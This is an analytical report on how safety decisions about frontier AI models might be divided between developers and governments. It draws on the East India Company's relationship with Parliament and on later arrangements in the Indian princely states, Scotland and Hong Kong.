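# Dividing safety decisions between AI developers and the state

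## The decisions to be divided and the ways a state can keep control

One problem in AI governance is how to divide safety decisions between developers and the state, and what a government should be able to do when it thinks a developer has decided badly. A developer is a company that trains its own AI models. A safety decision sets how much risk an AI system may pose, or what anyone does about that risk. Developers make many of these decisions through internal governance, meaning a company's own rules and bodies, such as its responsible officers and board committees. Governments make others through laws, agencies and courts.

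The question of how to divide these decisions arises mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws often identify by the amount of computation used to train them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the most serious dangers (attacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons, loss of human control) could stem largely from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A company that goes ahead accepts some risk, much of which falls on people outside the company.

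States faced the same difficulty long before computers. They have let trading companies govern territory and aircraft makers certify parts of their own aircraft.

### Eight safety decisions

"Safety" is too broad to divide as a whole, so the list below breaks it into separate decisions. This list and the list of five arrangements after it were made for this report and don't come from any statute or standard.

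1. How much risk is acceptable: what likelihood of what harm people should have to bear in return for a system's benefits.
2. Which capability thresholds call for which safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, at which stated safeguards become due.
3. Who tests the model, with how much access and for how long.
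4. Whether the safeguards suffice. Tests show what a model can do; someone must then judge whether the filters, monitoring and security around it hold that ability in check.
5. Whether to go on training the model, or to use it internally. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, for instance to write the company's own software.
6. Whether to release the model, and to whom: the public, customers who have proved their identity, or a short list of trusted organisations.
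7. What to report, to whom and how soon.
8. Who may halt, recall or punish. To halt is to stop training or use, to recall is to withdraw a model already in use, and punishment runs from a fine to the loss of permission to operate.

Other industries make the first decision explicitly, with numerical limits. In American aviation, Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In 2024 AI companies did not appear to have limits of this kind, and estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to compare with such limits.

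Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend deriving capability thresholds from a stated limit on risk. Someone first states the acceptable risk, then maps the routes by which a model could cause the harm, then works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which governs the daily decisions. Capability thresholds have become the most common kind in developers' own policies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Forum, an industry body, concedes that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk. A developer that writes capability thresholds without the earlier steps has still decided how much risk is acceptable, but without saying so.

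Internal use is listed separately because it comes first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that companies will run their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has access. This use can escape regulation, since *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that some frameworks cover only external deployment and others have broad exemptions for research. A list built around a single model also leaves out dangers that have little to do with any one model's properties, such as an insider sabotaging safety-critical systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating a developer's activities as a whole to account for such dangers.

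### Five ways to hold a decision

For each of the eight, a state can choose among five arrangements, which run from least to most public control.

1. Leave the decision to the developer. Only the general law applies, mostly after harm has occurred.
2. Leave it to the developer but require disclosure. The company decides as it likes and must tell the state or the public what it decided.
3. Leave it to the developer subject to a veto power, which is the state's right to overrule a particular decision that it otherwise leaves to another body.
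4. Delegate it under supervision. A delegated power belongs to the state, which lets a company or some other body use it on set terms and can take it back.
5. Reserve it. The state keeps a reserved power for itself, and the developer may not use it.

A veto is of little use without disclosure, which seems the mildest form of control, because officials cannot overrule decisions they don't know about. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what a state would need to know about a company's internal use of a model: its capabilities, what the company uses it for, the safeguards, and who in the company is in charge.

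If the state does nothing, a company subject to a veto can go ahead, whereas a company acting under a delegation needs a grant from the state, which can expire. In practice the distinction is less clear. Bamberger (2006), in *Regulation as Delegation*, observed that American agencies increasingly prescribe a broad outcome, such as reducing some risk, and leave firms wide discretion over what the outcome means and how to reach it. He argued that this is better understood as delegation of the kind Congress makes to agencies, and that inspections and threats of punishment are poor tools for overseeing someone's judgment. On his view, a law that tells developers to "manage serious risks appropriately" has delegated the first two decisions on the list to them, even if the law doesn't call this delegation.

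### Reasons for placing a decision on one side

The usual argument for letting the developer decide is that it has the relevant knowledge. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, note that some knowledge is hard to pass on. One can either pass it to whoever has the right to decide, or give that right to whoever has the knowledge. The difficulty of passing knowledge on is easy to underrate. Afterwards it may be obvious that one easily shared fact would have changed the decision, but nobody knew beforehand which fact it would be, so all of the experience would have had to be passed on. An engineer who has worked with a model for months has a great deal of knowledge like that. An agency can hire such people, but it has to do so before it can use what they know. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares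 five American proposals, most of which give government the main oversight role, and finds that four of them assume government has the technical talent for its tasks.

But developers don't have all the relevant knowledge. Engineers have no special insight into how much danger the public will tolerate, and a state may know things about hostile governments that it cannot share.

Companies also tend to act faster than the state. Narayanan and colleagues note that new capabilities reach the public faster than policymakers can react. A developer can change a filter overnight, but it cannot order a competitor to do the same, so the state may be faster when several companies must stop at once.

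But it also matters who bears the harm and who profits from a lenient decision. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide any decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and monitoring the result. They argue that when the people who propose and carry out decisions do not bear most of the losses, organisations survive by giving approval and monitoring to others. They were writing about investors' money in private organisations. Their reasoning makes a stronger case for separation when applied to AI, but offers a weaker remedy. A board can check managers on the shareholders' behalf, but the shareholders may also gain from an early release, and the victims of a cyberattack are not represented on the board.

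The law could leave the decision with the developer but make it pay for any damage, which would give it a reason to be careful. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether the authority or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the full harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability may fall short for AI because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed any company's assets and victims may be unable to trace an attack to a model, but a regulator may also know too little to set the right rule. Using a formal model, Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that combining the two is generally better than relying on either alone.

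A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in an afternoon, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) once strangers have copied them. Steps that cannot be undone therefore call for a second opinion beforehand, while inspection afterwards may be enough for the rest. Refusing a release can be reversed, though any good the model would have done in the meantime is lost.

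Testing is the decision for which researchers have examined several of these reasons together. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes and found public bodies more involved where outsiders could suffer great harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking a firm's claims was expensive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every step of an audit. For radio devices, private auditors collect and assess the security evidence, and officials assess the auditors. Based on this comparison, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies join directly in AI tests that need access to a model's inner workings. This might take hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. The comparison did not measure whether the audits worked.

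Coercion is different because a company cannot gain the power to coerce by hiring better people. Jensen and Meckling note that any right to decide ultimately rests on the state's police powers, meaning the threat of force. A developer may close a customer's account, but it has no authority to raid the customer's office. There is also a wider question of legitimacy. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define acceptable risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, doubts in its textbook that companies have the legitimacy to decide for entire populations.

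The last reason supports the opposite conclusion. An official who can block a dangerous model can also block a harmless one, to help a favoured competitor or to punish a company for its politics. A government that sees every model first may also keep the most useful abilities for its own spies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that, even among independent evaluators, political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which disclosure and recusal can manage. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would restrain the state, though the criteria and the right of appeal would also slow it down.

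### One model under two extremes

Suppose a developer has almost finished training a model and plans to release it in four weeks. Its staff place the model in a simulated company network and tell it to reach the payroll server. In seven of twenty attempts, the model finds a previously unrecorded software flaw and uses it to reach the server without help. A bank could use the same skill to find flaws in its own systems. A rival developer will have a comparable model within a month or two.

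The developer has a safety framework, a published document that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and sets out what it will do if it finds them. Such documents rely largely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as if-then commitments. In this invented framework, if a model can break into "well-defended" networks on its own, then the developer must monitor accounts for misuse and add filters that block attack requests.

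In the first arrangement, the developer makes every decision and has no duty to tell anyone. The company has never written down how many break-ins a year would be too many, so its managers settle the acceptable risk by default, with a launch date in view. They also wrote the threshold for requiring safeguards, which uses the word "well-defended". Because the simulated network had no security team on duty, they reason that safeguards may not be strictly required, but they add a filter anyway to be prudent. The testers ask for six more weeks and get ten days. An outside firm could help, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. This developer chooses the firm and offers it a chat window. The team that built the filter then judges it good enough.

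No outsider asks about internal use, although the company's programmers have been running the model on its own code for a month, on machines connected to the servers that store the model. Because of the rival, the developer releases the model on time and to every customer, with a report that mentions "improved cyber skills". No one warns the maintainers of the flawed software. Eleven weeks later, a customer gets past the filter and shuts down a hospital group's laboratory systems. The developer closes the account within the hour and fixes the filter by evening, faster than any agency could have. But it cannot arrest the customer or make the rival fix the same weakness. No authority has the power to penalise the developer, which may have acted in good faith throughout, and the hospitals can sue only if they manage to trace the attack.

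If the state alone made all eight decisions, a ministry would set the acceptable risk, which it has a mandate to do. But nobody could estimate how likely this model is to cause a serious break-in, so officials would have nothing to compare with their limit and would rely on impressions. Their capability thresholds would be two years old and would cover a model that assists a human attacker, but not one that plans the attack alone.

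Testing is a worse problem. The developer's own staff discovered the ability, but under this arrangement they have no authority to look for it and some reason not to, since a discovery would stop the project. The agency has thirty testers and a queue of models. When the testers reach this one, they must learn from the engineers how to get its best performance, and the engineers are reluctant to teach them. The developer would also like to change its filter twice a week as people find new ways around it, but each change needs approval, so a weak filter stays in place during the review. Requests to continue training or to try the model internally arrive daily, and officials either hold up the work or sign the requests without reading them.

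The release comes five months late. In that time, banks and hospitals have no tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and a foreign developer releases something similar. The state also controls the reports. Its intelligence service asks to keep the unrecorded flaw secret for use against other governments, and the software stays unrepaired. The power to halt, recall and punish finally gives the state the right tools, which it can also use against the rival. But the office that gave the approval would also have to find fault, and a minister whom the company has publicly criticised could use these powers to hurt it.

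Few specialists favour leaving decisions entirely to companies or entirely to governments, at least for the first two decisions. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The proposal that companies alone should set thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest score of all 98 statements. Leaving it to governments alone averaged −0.42, and letting companies set them now and governments later averaged −1.03. These scores reflect opinions from two years ago. The experts also disagreed about the middle ground. The statement that companies should have the primary responsibility for identifying adequate safeguards and putting them in place was among the five on which they disagreed most.

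## The East India Company under Crown and Parliament, 1600 to 1858

The East India Company was an English trading company that came to govern much of India. In 1600 it held a monopoly on trade and the power to make rules for its own members and staff. By 1800 it collected taxes, ran courts and had a larger army than England's. From 1773 Parliament gradually took control of its decisions. For its last 74 years in government, the Company worked under a board of ministers who could rewrite its orders. Those years tested an arrangement between company control and state control, in which the company had most of the knowledge and the state could veto its decisions.

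### What the charters granted and kept back

Elizabeth I granted the East India Company its first charter on 31 December 1600. According to Ilbert's *The Government of India* (1922), the charter gave the Company the sole English right to trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan. The Company could also make rules for its members and employees and enforce them with fines and imprisonment, much as an English town or guild could in its own affairs.

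The Crown limited the powers it granted the Company. The Company's rules had to be reasonable and could not conflict with English law. The Company could not trade in a place held by a friendly Christian ruler who objected. The grant lasted fifteen years, and the Crown could end it on two years' notice if the trade did not seem to profit the realm.

Ilbert thinks the Company's monopoly made sense at the time. International law did not apply in the Indian Ocean, and competition in trade there meant war. Merchants needed an association strong enough to bargain with local rulers, discipline its own agents and fight off European rivals, and no state could support more than one.

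The Company gained the powers of a state later, through charter renewals and additions that the political scientist Swati Srivastava traces in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022). At first it could wage war only with the Crown's ships. From 1661 it could raise its own forces, choose their commanders and make peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 Charles II gave it Bombay, part of his wife's dowry, with "full and absolute Dominion, and Sovereignty". By 1677 it could mint money.

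These grants left it unclear who had final authority. In 1683 the Company went to trial against Thomas Sandys, a merchant who had tried to trade without its licence. The Company argued that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts and the diplomacy that made trade with Asia possible. The court found for the Company but held that power over this trade, like power over war and peace, belonged to the King. It added that long possession of the trade would "in time give a right". Two years later the directors took the view that the authority of Crown and Parliament stopped at the borders of England and Wales.

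The Company also drew authority from grants made by the Mughal emperor and other Indian rulers. The directors told their staff to take these grants in the Company's name, not the nation's. When a power came from an Indian ruler, it was hard to argue that England had delegated it or could take it back.

### Bengal and the first controls, 1757 to 1783

The East India Company's troops under Robert Clive won Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Company obtained the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes there, from the Mughals. It now taxed about ten million Bengalis, twice the population of England. Parliament opened an inquiry into who owned the revenue but settled for an annual payment of £400,000 from the Company without deciding the question. Within three years the Company could not make the payment. Srivastava blames corruption, wars and the loss of its American tea trade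 to Dutch smugglers.

The Company needed a bailout of £1.5 million, and the government attached conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general in charge in Bengal and set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta. The Act changed little in London. According to *The India Board (1784-1858)* (Foster, 1917), the Company's main new duty there was to send a Secretary of State a copy of every non-commercial despatch from India. Ministers could now read about a war some five months after it happened, but the Act gave them no general power to overrule the Company's orders. Lord North, the prime minister, chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal. He also kept the Company's monopoly in place, because it was the main channel through which Indian money reached Britain.

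An Act of 1781 required the Company to show the government its outgoing administrative despatches as well, and to obey the government's directions on war, peace and dealings with other powers. The state now formally controlled the most dangerous decisions, but the people who carried them out still owed their jobs to the directors. In June 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove Warren Hastings, the governor-general, for unlawfully imprisoning the raja of Benares. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October, because Hastings was gaining ground in a war against the Marathas and they thought it a bad time to weaken his authority.

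In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed a bill to transfer the whole government of the Indian territories from the Company to seven commissioners, named at first by Parliament and later by the King. The Commons passed it by a large majority. Opponents outside the Company feared that party nominees would hand out Indian posts for party purposes, and the King, who disliked the ministry, used the bill's unpopularity to have the Lords reject it. This first attempt to reserve these powers for the state failed partly because people distrusted how politicians would use them.

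### How the Board of Control worked

The India Act of 1784, introduced by the next prime minister, William Pitt, left the Company its commerce and appointments but put its civil, military and revenue affairs under a new Board of Control. The Board had up to six members, including the Chancellor of the Exchequer and a Secretary of State. All belonged to the Privy Council, the Crown's senior advisers, and the King could dismiss them from the Board at will. The directors readily accepted this arrangement. Foster points out that ministers, rather than the directors, would now have to justify the management of India to Parliament.

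The Board worked through despatches, the written orders sent from London to India. Company officials drafted them, but the Board had to approve any that dealt with matters other than commerce, and it could change the text if it gave its reasons in writing. It could also tell the Company to prepare a draft on a given subject. If the Company failed to do so, or the matter was urgent, the Board wrote its own and passed it to the Secret Committee, three directors who signed it and sent it out in the Company's name. The directors had to send the Board's orders whether they agreed or not, according to Archives Hub's *Records of the Board of Commissioners for the Affairs of India*. An official in Calcutta could therefore receive an order in the Company's name that the Company opposed.

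The Act gave the Board fourteen days to return a draft, which was far too short for busy ministers facing several long documents at once. Both sides got around this limit by using an unofficial draft, called a "Previous Communication", which the staff of the Company's chairman sent to the Board with the supporting papers once he had approved it. The Board's officials reviewed it at leisure and suggested changes. The chairman decided which to accept, and the directors approved the result. The fourteen days began only when the formal draft then went to the Board. If the chairman had refused a change, the Board had to decide whether to insist on it.

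In 1852 the Company's secretary told a parliamentary committee that more than half of these informal drafts came back unaltered, and that many of the changes to the rest affected little more than the wording. The Board altered no more than 5 per cent of the formal drafts. I would not take these figures as evidence of a weak veto, because by the formal stage both sides already knew what the Board would accept, and the Company's clerks could often guess it before they began to write. There is no good way to check this, since most of the informal drafts were destroyed, apparently in 1867.

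The directors could, however, recall a governor, and the Board could not stop them. At most, it could make the Company praise an official whom the directors wanted to condemn. One witness in 1832 claimed that this had happened to Lord William Bentinck, the governor of Madras, whose dismissal was supposedly sent in a despatch full of praise. A later witness corrected this account, saying that the Board had only softened the directors' criticism.

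Disputes over the Board's powers went to the King in Council. Foster knows of only two cases in which the directors resisted to the end, and the Board's veto survived both. The first concerned a Major Hart, who had supplied rice to the army and whose claim the Board wanted to settle on terms the directors thought exorbitant. They held out from 1808 to 1816, until the Privy Council had ruled against them and a court had ordered them to sign. The second, in 1832, concerned a banking house's claims against the ruler of Hyderabad. The judges held that the directors had accepted the Board's authority over the matter simply by submitting a draft.

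Distance weakened the Board's control more than the directors' resistance did. A letter took about five months to reach India and the reply took another five, long enough for a governor to start a war and make peace. The Board could amend any instruction, but it could not control what happened before the instruction arrived. The Act of 1784 forbade schemes of conquest, yet the Company fought Mysore again in 1789–92 and 1798–99. Some of that fighting may have suited ministers, so it does not show that the veto had failed.

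Officials in India could also interpret their orders freely. The directors had told Hastings to stay out of disputes between the "Country Powers", meaning the Indian states. In June 1784, shortly before Pitt's Act, he justified interfering in a conflict in Delhi by arguing that the Mughal emperor's authority was too fleeting for him to count as a Country Power. When the new Act required cuts in the number of Indian offices, the directors wrote that they often could not discover what an office was worth. They left the first decision to Hastings and kept only the final approval. The directors were admitting to the problem Jensen and Meckling described, that some knowledge is hard to pass on.

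### From shared control to direct rule, 1793 to 1858

The Act of 1793 renewed the monopoly for twenty years and formally allowed the directors to ask the Board to reconsider a change. It also gave salaries to some of the Board's members, and charged these and the Board's other running costs to the Indian revenues that the Board oversaw.

The Company's dealings with Henry Dundas, who ran the Board of Control in practice from 1784 to 1801, look worse. In 1800 he suggested that the Company buy two houses in Downing Street, one for the Board's offices and the other as a residence for its president, who was Dundas himself. The directors agreed, though he left office before he could move in. The Company gave him a pension of £2,000 a year to thank him for helping to prolong its monopoly, and after his death it voted £20,000 towards his debts. Foster recounts this as office history and doesn't suggest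 that the money bought particular decisions, but a supervisor who could expect such gratitude had a reason not to be too strict.

In 1813 Parliament opened the India trade to other merchants and left the Company a monopoly only on the China trade. It also extended the time for reviewing a draft from fourteen days to two months. A fuller edition of Ilbert's *The Government of India* records that the Company kept its patronage but now needed the Crown's approval for the higher offices. The state thus began to share control over appointments, the one power the directors had used to defy Parliament in 1782.

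The Act of 1833 ended the Company's trade altogether. Trade had been the main business outside the Board's control, so the Board now oversaw almost everything the Company did. The Board had begun as six ministers deciding together, but by then it hardly met. Its minutes stop without explanation in 1816, and from 1841 each royal commission named only a president, who in effect decided alone. The law still required a second signature on important documents, but this had become a formality, and a junior clerk usually took them to the Lord Privy Seal to be signed.

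When the arrangement came up for review in 1852, many people asked why the Company should have any part in government. John Stuart Mill, testifying for the Company, warned that handing India to a single Secretary of State would create "the most complete despotism", because neither Parliament nor the public could effectively check him. Mill had a stake in the outcome, but his argument has some force, because under the divided system the Board had to explain its changes to people who knew the subject and could object. Parliament compromised in 1853. It kept the Company but cut the number of directors from 24 to 18, let the Crown appoint six of them, and opened the civil service to competition.

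The mutinies of 1857 hastened the end of Company rule. An Act of 1858 transferred the government of India to the Crown under a Secretary of State, advised by a council of fifteen. The Company's directors elected seven of the council's first members, and the Board's president became the first Secretary of State. The transfer changed less at the top than it might appear, because ministers had been taking over the decisions for decades.

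### How delegated power became a claimed right

Misrule and debt explain much of Parliament's interest in the Company. Srivastava argues that Parliament also took an interest because the Company stopped treating its powers as delegated. She worked from the records of all 16,740 meetings of its managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795.

The term "sovereignty" was not yet well established, so she could not just search for it. She found that the directors usually claimed sovereignty in the language of "rights", so she read the minutes for that language and counted how often the Company's sovereignty came up as an agenda item. Her yearly counts for directors' meetings from 1750 to 1775 rise around peace agreements with the French and Dutch companies, rise again after the grant of the *diwani*, and peak in 1773. She concludes that war, and especially the negotiations that followed, pushed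 the Company to work out what it ruled and by what right. After the conquest of Bengal, the Company came to describe its privilege from Crown and Parliament as a right that it possessed itself.

The change in wording is part of her evidence. In 1698 the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a rival company, but in 1773 they spoke only of rights. I find this less persuasive than the rest of the study, because they used "rights and privileges" again ten years later in their petition against Fox's bill. The peak in 1773 is also ambiguous, since any company will talk about its rights while Parliament debates a bill to reduce them. The directors had been putting limits on the Crown's authority as early as the 1680s, so Bengal seems to have made an old claim bolder and much more valuable.

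Hastings is the clearest case. The House of Commons impeached him, and his trial opened in 1788. At the trial, the politician Edmund Burke read out a statement in which Hastings said that his rights over Benares came from Mughal law and custom, not from any Act of Parliament. Burke replied that the Company was a "subordinate sovereign power" and that Parliament had never delegated absolute power to anyone. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. Clive, whose fortune Parliament had investigated in the 1770s, had also escaped punishment. Srivastava nevertheless sees the trial as a turning point because it publicly established that the Company had to answer to Parliament and prepared the way for stricter control.

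### The comparison with AI developers

Several writers think AI developers are following the Company's path. In an essay quoted by *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Allison Stanger calls the leading laboratories "the AI Raj" and argues that private power is again taking over public functions. *The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extends the comparison to a sequence in which a country first comes to rely on a foreign developer's models, which it cannot audit, copy or refuse. The developer then sets the norms for their use, and eventually the country loses what the paper calls cognitive sovereignty. As remedies, the paper proposes fairer access to computing power, compulsory transparency about how models behave, and guarantees that a country can switch to another supplier.

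That argument is about countries in Bengal's position and is of little use for understanding a developer's relations with its own government. Bengal did trade heavily with the Company, but the sequence leaves out the decisive step, the battle the Company won to take control of the province.

Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) use a more careful method in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, which compares the East India companies with SpaceX and other space firms. They look for particular mechanisms: firms that serve both commerce and the state, a legal vacuum, monopoly, blurred public and private interests, and rivalry between states. Where possible, they use measurements, comparing each trading company's peak share of shipping on the Cape route with SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide, which rose from under 10 per cent in 2014 to almost 80 per cent in 2025. They also acknowledge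 that the comparison is limited because space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax.

They mention AI only in passing, as a field where the same dynamics might apply, and some of them do. A government that fears falling behind a rival has a reason to be lenient with its own developers, as North had a reason to protect the monopoly that brought Indian money home. But several developers compete at the frontier, so none has as much leverage over its government as a sole supplier would. Developers also don't operate in the same legal vacuum. They govern no territory and command no army, and their offices, engineers and data centres are mostly in countries with working courts, where an inspector could arrive the same day.

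Some authors doubt that this will last. An article reposted by The Living Library predicts that AI firms will use digital infrastructure and complex corporate structures to escape national regulators, and will fund the safety evidence and draft the standards meant to restrain them. The second danger seems to me more serious. Moving a data centre or several hundred specialists is slow and visible, whereas an inspector who arrives promptly may still depend on the developer to explain what he is looking at. The directors depended on Hastings in the same way, and faster ships would not have fully solved that problem.

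The other large difference is that the Company needed a charter to operate, while an AI developer does not need one to train a model. Marcuzzi and Terzi conclude that states usually intervened only after the harm from waiting had become hard to ignore, and the bailout of 1773 and the mutinies of 1857 fit that pattern. The Acts of 1793, 1813 and 1833 fit it less well, because they came at regular intervals, when the Company's privileges were up for renewal. Marcuzzi and Terzi treat renewal as the state's main chance to extract concessions. A government has no such chance with an AI developer, because it has no charter to withhold or renegotiate. A legislature that wants this leverage has to create it, for example by requiring a licence that expires.

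## Self-governing territories and company districts, 1858 to 2024

After an Act of 1858 ended the East India Company's rule, local princes went on ruling about two-fifths of India's land and a fifth of its people under British supremacy. Later sovereigns made comparable arrangements with Scotland, Hong Kong and a Florida district that the Walt Disney company controlled. In all four places, the sovereign let another body govern but kept some powers for itself. The arrangements differed in whether those powers were written down, who settled disputes about their limits, and when the sovereign stepped in. A law that leaves some safety decisions with AI developers has to deal with the same three questions.

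### The Indian princes and an undefined reserve

British officials called their supremacy over the princes paramountcy. Only forty of the 562 states and estates had treaties with Britain. In the others, paramountcy rested on grants, custom and earlier British decisions. Even a treaty did not reliably indicate what Britain would do. In 1800 the East India Company declared that it had "no manner of concern" with the subjects or servants of the Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled the most important of the states. By 1804 the British had pushed through the appointment of their own candidate as Hyderabad's chief minister, and in 1820, after the state's administration had fallen into chaos, British officers began to supervise its districts.

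In 1927 a group of Indian princes asked for an inquiry into their relationship with the Crown. Their lawyers argued for a fixed list that gave the Crown rights only over foreign affairs and external and internal security. The Indian States Committee (1929), three men appointed by the British government, rejected the list as contrary to history, because Britain had also intervened to suppress infanticide, run famine relief and deal with unfit rulers. The Committee could not find a formula that covered all this, and concluded that paramountcy "must remain paramount" because changing conditions could always produce unexpected situations.

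That argument has some force for AI. A legislature that lists every danger for which an agency may halt a model will probably omit one that matters three years later. But the princes could not tell in advance what they were allowed to do, and the Crown decided its own disputes with them. In 1926 the Viceroy told the Nizam that Britain had the right to decide all disputes between itself and a state, and that a court of arbitration could only give advice. The Government of India had accepted a fairer procedure in 1920, in which a judge and a nominee from each side would investigate a dispute. But an inquiry could begin only if the Viceroy thought it desirable, and by 1929 nobody had used the procedure.

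Britain did not intervene often. The Indian States Committee counted eighteen active interventions in ten years, nine of them for misgovernment and four for extravagance or debt. Three rulers lost their powers. Some princes complained that Britain had acted too late in certain cases. The Committee took the record as proof that the Viceroy's discretion was safe. The record is weaker evidence than that, because a prince who quietly followed a British officer's advice would not have appeared in the count.

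The princes also depended on Britain, as sovereign, not to transfer its rights over them to a future Indian government without their agreement. They asked it not to, and the Committee supported them. In 1947 Britain let paramountcy lapse, and within a few years India and Pakistan had absorbed nearly all the states.

### Scotland's written list and its veto

The *Scotland Act 1998* takes the approach that the princes' lawyers wanted. A schedule to the Act lists the matters that the UK Parliament at Westminster reserves, such as the constitution, foreign affairs, defence and the currency. The list is detailed. Westminster keeps control of firearms but has given up control of most air weapons, and it keeps control of betting but lets the Scottish Parliament limit the number of gaming machines that charge more than £10 a play in some betting shops.

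Courts decide what the list of reserved matters means. The Lord Advocate, the Scottish government's senior law officer, asked the UK Supreme Court whether the Scottish Parliament could legislate for a second referendum on independence. In *Reference by the Lord Advocate of devolution issues* (2022), the court considered the proposed bill's purpose and likely effects. All five judges held that the bill had more than a "loose or consequential connection" with a reserved matter, because a vote would have had important political consequences for the Union even if it changed no law. The Scottish government got this ruling before introducing the bill. A developer unsure whether a decision is its own to make could use a similar procedure to ask first and avoid a penalty.

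The court applies the list, but the UK government and Parliament can change it. In 2013 they altered it so that Scotland could hold the 2014 referendum, and in 2022 the UK government refused to do so again. Westminster can even change the limits of Scotland's powers during a dispute. In 2018 the Attorney General and Advocate General for Scotland, in their *Applicants Written Case*, asked the Supreme Court to rule on an entire Scottish bill about the law after Brexit. The judges found that most of the bill was within the Scottish Parliament's powers when it passed. By the time they ruled, however, Westminster had enacted its own Brexit law, which put much of the bill outside those powers.

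Section 35 of the Act also lets the Secretary of State, a UK minister, veto bills that the Scottish Parliament has the power to pass. The minister can veto a bill if it changes the law as it applies to reserved matters and the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that the change would harm how that law works. The minister can also veto a bill to protect defence, national security or international obligations. The minister must give reasons and act within four weeks of the bill's passing.

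No minister used this power until 17 January 2023. The Scottish Parliament had voted by 86 to 39 to let people change their legal gender without a medical diagnosis. The Secretary of State, Alister Jack, blocked the bill. He said it would create two sets of gender certificates within one country, invite fraudulent applications and interfere with equality law, which is reserved to Westminster. Scottish ministers challenged the order in court, where the Lord Advocate argued that if it stood, a minister could veto any Scottish bill he disliked by describing his disagreement as an adverse effect.

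Haldane (2023), in *Opinion of Lady Haldane*, agreed that the veto would have been unlawful if it rested only on a policy disagreement, but found no evidence that it did. She then asked whether Jack's decision was rational, which is a much easier test to pass than whether it was right. Most of the material he had supported the same conclusion, and he had commissioned no statistical analysis of the harm a rise in applications might do. The judge thought this acceptable for someone with four weeks to decide. Another minister might have reached the opposite decision "with equal propriety". The Scottish government did not appeal, according to the Institute for Government's *The use of Section 35 of the Scotland Act*.

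The ruling follows the Act's wording closely and leaves the courts a small role. When a veto depends on a prediction, and a court asks only whether a reasonable person could have made that prediction, the minister in practice decides where the boundary lies. The same would probably be true of an official who vetoed a model's release because of harm that nobody had yet observed.

The four-week limit protects the Scottish Parliament because the UK government can no longer use this veto on a bill once that time has passed. The duty to consult gave the Parliament much less protection. UK officials had received the bill before its introduction in March 2022, yet the Lord Advocate complained that nobody had raised the possibility of a veto while the Scottish Parliament was considering it. The two governments had a memorandum on consulting each other, but Haldane could not enforce it because it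 was a political agreement.

### Hong Kong and the power to interpret

On paper, Hong Kong has more autonomy than Scotland. Under its constitution, the Basic Law, which took effect when Britain returned the territory to China in 1997, Beijing controls defence and foreign affairs, while Hong Kong has its own currency, customs and courts, including a Court of Final Appeal. But Article 158 gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a political body in Beijing, the power to interpret the Basic Law. Hong Kong's judges may interpret provisions on the territory's own affairs. If a final judgment depends on provisions about Beijing's responsibilities or its relationship with Hong Kong, they must first ask the Standing Committee for an interpretation and follow it.

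The Standing Committee interpreted the Basic Law five times between 1999 and 2016, only once at the request of the Court of Final Appeal. The first interpretation followed a case the Hong Kong government lost about which mainland residents had the right to live in the territory, after which it asked Beijing for a different reading. In 2016 the Standing Committee ruled on how legislators must take their oaths while a Hong Kong court was still considering the case of two elected members, both of whom lost their seats.

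The division of powers between Beijing and Hong Kong left a gap in national security law. Article 23 of the Basic Law required Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason, secession and subversion. The Hong Kong government introduced a bill in 2003 but withdrew it after about half a million people marched against it. On 30 June 2020, a year after mass protests began, Beijing enacted a national security law for Hong Kong. It relied on Article 18, which allows national laws to apply in Hong Kong if they concern defence, foreign affairs or other matters outside the territory's autonomy.

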